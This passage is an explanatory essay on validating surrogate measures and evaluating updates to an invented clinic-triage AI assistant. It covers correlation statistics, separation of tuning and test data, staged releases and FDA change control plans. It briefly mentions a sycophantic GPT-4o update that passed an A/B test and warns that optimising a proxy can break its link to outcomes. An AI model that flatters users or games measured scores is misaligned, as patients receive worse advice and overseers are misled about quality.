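Developers can't wait months to judge every change, so they rely on a *surrogate measure*, a quick measure they use because they believe it predicts an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. OpenAI called its offline evaluations "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". The organisations that Fuletra and You interviewed also use proxies. Pinky Promise, a women's reproductive health service, tracks whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms clear up, the second of which is very nearly the outcome itself. Adalat AI, which builds tools for courts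 with long backlogs, treats productivity gains as a proxy for better justice, though faster courts may not be fairer.

Medicine has a well-known example of the danger of relying on surrogate measures. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, patients taking the drugs died more than twice as often. Suppressing the irregular beats with these drugs did not prevent deaths, even though the beats predicted death among untreated patients.

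The same can happen with software. Suppose patients who finish a conversation with the invented assistant get care sooner than those who give up. The developer cuts the number of questions so that more people finish. The completion rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but the assistant no longer asks about a stiff neck, and urgent patients wait as long as before. To use completion as a surrogate, the developer needs evidence that *versions* with higher completion rates produce better outcomes.

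#### Five releases are too few

Suppose the network has measured the effect of five releases of the assistant against its present service. The figures are invented.

| Release | Score on written cases | Effect on urgent patients seen within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | +1 point |
| 2 | 89% | +3 points |
| 3 | 90% | +2 points |
| 4 | 91% | +5 points |
| 5 | 92% | +4 points |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.8, which sounds strong. To find its margin of error, statisticians usually convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which chance errors are roughly symmetric:

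*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)] = ½ ln(1.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.10.

With *n* releases, the standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), which is 1/√2 or about 0.71 here. The 95 per cent interval for *z* therefore runs from about −0.29 to 2.48, which converts to correlations of −0.28 to 0.99. The data are compatible with an almost perfect surrogate, and also with one that has a weak negative correlation with the outcome. If the network had 20 releases with the same correlation, the interval would be 0.55 to 0.92.

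Even that calculation is too favorable, because it treats the releases as independent. Each release builds on the last, and staff may be getting better at using the assistant, so the score and the effect could both rise over time for unrelated reasons. The developer should also check whether a change in the score predicts a change in the effect. In the table, the score rises by one point at every update, but the effect rises twice and falls twice, so a developer who took each extra point as an improvement would have been wrong twice.

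The relationship also has to hold at different sites. Better advice may well bring urgent patients in sooner at a clinic with available appointments, but it may make no difference at one that is full by nine every morning. A surrogate that the developer checked only at the first clinic will overestimate the benefit at the second.

A fair way to validate a surrogate is to use the score to predict the effect that each outcome evaluation will measure. The developer records the prediction beforehand, for clinics whose data it did not use to work out how the score relates to outcomes. If the predictions are consistently close enough to the measured effects, the managers can reasonably rely on the score for small updates between studies. They would still need an occasional outcome evaluation, because tuning on the score can break its relationship to outcomes (Goodhart's law). Few developers will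 ever have 20 releases with measured outcomes, so most surrogates are better for rejecting bad versions than for showing that a good one helps people.

### A working arrangement for the clinics

The developer can learn from outcomes without spoiling the next evaluation if everyone agrees beforehand who will see what. Suppose all twelve clinics in the invented network are now willing to take part. The arrangement might work like this.

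1. The developer scores new versions on its written cases and drops the ones that do badly.
2. It tries the survivors at four development clinics, where it can read conversations with patients' consent, talk to receptionists and make changes.
3. It chooses one version and freezes the model, instructions, tools and safety rules.
4. The university measures outcomes at four other clinics, where it randomly assigns some patients to the present service.
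5. The managers receive the full results, and the developer receives them at an agreed level of detail.
6. The university judges the next version at the last four clinics, which the developer has not yet seen.

For the first step, Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) gives similar advice to programmers choosing a model. It recommends using benchmarks to rule out weak candidates, then comparing the rest on five to ten of the team's own everyday tasks, and repeating the comparison whenever the model or its tools change. Five to ten tasks can expose a model that fails badly, but they can't show which of two good models is better.

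The level of detail in the fifth step is a compromise. A finding such as "Patients over 75 often give up at the third question" shows the developer what to fix without providing any conversations to fit the assistant to. Once the managers have made their decision, the university can also share individual conversations, with patients' consent, and those patients then belong to the development data. But if the assistant makes a dangerous error, such as telling someone with signs of meningitis to rest at home, the university should give the developer the whole conversation the same day, even though the repair will create a new version halfway through the study. The university would then report results from before and after the repair separately.

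The network will run out of unseen clinics after two rounds. It could then join with other networks or use new patients at the same clinics, although the developer may have fitted the assistant to local habits that other clinics don't share.

#### Releasing in stages

The fourth step should begin with a few patients. In a *staged release*, a developer gives an update to a small group first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad update, but each stage can reveal only problems that somebody measures and that are common enough to appear. OpenAI's A/B test was an early stage of this kind, and the sycophantic update passed it.

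Suppose a new version of the invented assistant makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 2,000. A first stage of 500 patients has only a 22 per cent chance of including at least one such case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 6,000 patients, and someone still has to notice the mistake. If a harm builds up over many conversations, such as growing reliance on a flattering adviser, the stage must also last long enough for it to appear. The managers should therefore decide before the launch how long each stage will last, which results will stop it, and who can order a return to the old version.

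### When an update makes earlier evidence out of date

Since an outcome evaluation covers only the version it tested, somebody has to judge after each update how far the result still applies.

Medical device regulators have the most detailed rules for this. In the United States, a company must generally get a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves every few months, so the FDA lets companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes listed in it without applying again.

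The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that such a plan for AI should have three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. First, the company describes each planned change. Second, it gives a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results that the new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Assessing the changes together matters because they can interact, as they apparently did in GPT-4o.

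Much of the protocol is about keeping tuning and testing separate. The 2024 edition recommends test data that developers cannot use during development, generally from several sites other than those that supplied the training and tuning data. A company that wants to reuse test data should explain how it will stop its developers from learning too much about the data from the results.

The FDA also wants companies to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a company accepts any update that loses no more than 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with the previous version. Five updates that each lose 1 point would all pass, leaving the device 5 points less accurate than the version the FDA authorised. If a version misses its targets because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. IMDRF's *Essential Principles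 and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, takes the same position and limits plans to changes within the device's original purpose.

#### The skin lesion example

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses pictures of skin lesions to help primary care staff with diagnosis. The company has tested the software with one camera, and its plan allows it to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The company tests two more phones, finds equivalent performance and updates the labelling, so it doesn't have to apply again. If it wants to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan doesn't mention, it does have to submit a new application.

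It also has to apply again if it wants to offer the software directly to patients and tell them whether to see a dermatologist. The software could analyze the picture the same way, but nobody with medical training would be there to question the answer, and the FDA expects many new risks that the plan never considered. Bean and colleagues found that a lot can go wrong between a model's knowledge and a patient's decision, which is a good reason for this rule.

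A change listed in the plan can still fall outside it if the company tests the change differently. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to test it against a different standard for what counts as a correct answer. The company probably needs a new authorisation, since the FDA agreed to the change only on the basis of the original test.

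#### How far these plans can help

Most of the targets in the FDA's examples concern the device's performance, such as how many emergencies a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The ventilator example is an exception because the company also checks patients' outcomes. A plan with only performance targets can show whether accuracy held up after an update, but not whether doctors have begun to ignore the software because it now produces more output.

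Few companies use the plans so far. In a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had none and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Generative AI is a harder case, because a company can't list in advance everything that will change when it moves to a new general-purpose model. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use such models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering benchmark tests followed by "clinical confirmation", which could mean a silent trial or a study with patients. The agency also suggests repeating the benchmarks after release and having clinicians review samples of the output, since performance can drift without a distinct update. Lenz thinks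 change control plans could help, but objects that the agency hasn't explained how companies should set targets for software whose answers vary. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only, so none of this is policy yet.

The managers of the invented network could write a simpler rule into their contract. The table suggests how useful an earlier outcome study would be after various changes.

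| Change | Value of the earlier study |
|---|---|
| The developer corrects a clinic's address. | As much as before |
| The developer retrains the model on more cases, and it meets targets agreed in advance. | Probably still a fair guide, with closer monitoring for a few weeks |
| A new model asks half as many questions. | Weak evidence, because patients will tell it less |
| The assistant starts booking appointments itself. | Too little to rely on, so the university should run a new study |
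| Another network uses the same version without any nurses. | Weak evidence, because nobody takes over when a patient mentions chest pain |

In the last row, the developer has changed nothing. The managers should watch for changes in their own clinics as closely as they watch for updates.

### The case for joining tuning and outcome work

Many people who build these systems would find this arrangement too slow. A team that updates its product every month and waits a year for outcomes will make about a dozen changes before it knows whether the first one helped. Fuletra and You found that organisations often consider it impractical to evaluate a constantly changing system as if it were fixed. Many are also too small to run a study lasting several years while they build the product. They prefer frequent, rough signals that they can use to decide whether to continue, adapt or stop.

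The signals these organizations find most useful often serve both tuning and outcome evaluation. At Intelehealth, which supports doctors who see patients remotely, staff look at how much a doctor has to edit or override the AI's suggestions. Each edit shows the developer what to improve and gives some evidence about the quality of care. Pinky Promise doesn't divide its figures into product measures and user measures, because a patient who stops taking her medication may have received poor advice, or good advice that she didn't trust. A developer who sees only a summary of such cases may fix the wrong problem.

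There is also a moral argument for sharing outcome evidence promptly. Suppose the university knows in March that older patients are giving up, but waits until December to tell the developer, to keep its evaluation independent of the tuning. Some of those patients will have waited for care in the meantime so that the university could get a better estimate. A developer that tunes on real outcomes may also build a better system than one that tunes on written cases, even if its own figures then overstate the improvement.

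These are good reasons for developers to see outcome data early and often, but they don't show that the same data can also fairly measure the resulting product. Pinky Promise can study every patient who stops her medication this year, change its advice, and then see whether next year's patients do better than a comparison group. It can study the product and its users together throughout, as long as it chooses the version to evaluate before next year's patients arrive.

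The invented network could do this continuously. Each month, it would test an already frozen version on new patients, then send their records to the developer to help with the next version. A small, randomly chosen group of patients would stay on the present service for comparison. The developer would wait a few weeks for its data instead of a year, and would learn of the March problem by April.

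This makes the results somewhat less precise. With 1,000 urgent patients a year, the network sees about 83 a month, far too few to judge a single version. The university would have to pool many months of data and report an average over several versions, as in a trial of an update policy.

Monthly cohorts guard against lucky results, but they don't stop a developer from raising the measured outcome in a way that doesn't help patients. To prevent this, the university needs at least one important outcome that the developer never tunes on, such as time until treatment. OpenAI's A/B test had no such measure.

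How much separation is needed depends on what people will do with the result. A charity that is still finding out whether anyone wants its chatbot can mix tuning and evaluation, as long as it doesn't present the figures as proof of impact. Most of the organisations that Fuletra and You interviewed seem to be in that position, and the interviews don't show whether their quick signals predicted better health or fairer courts. A company that asks a hospital to replace its nurses' phone line with an AI system should have to show results from patients whose data it didn't use to develop the system.
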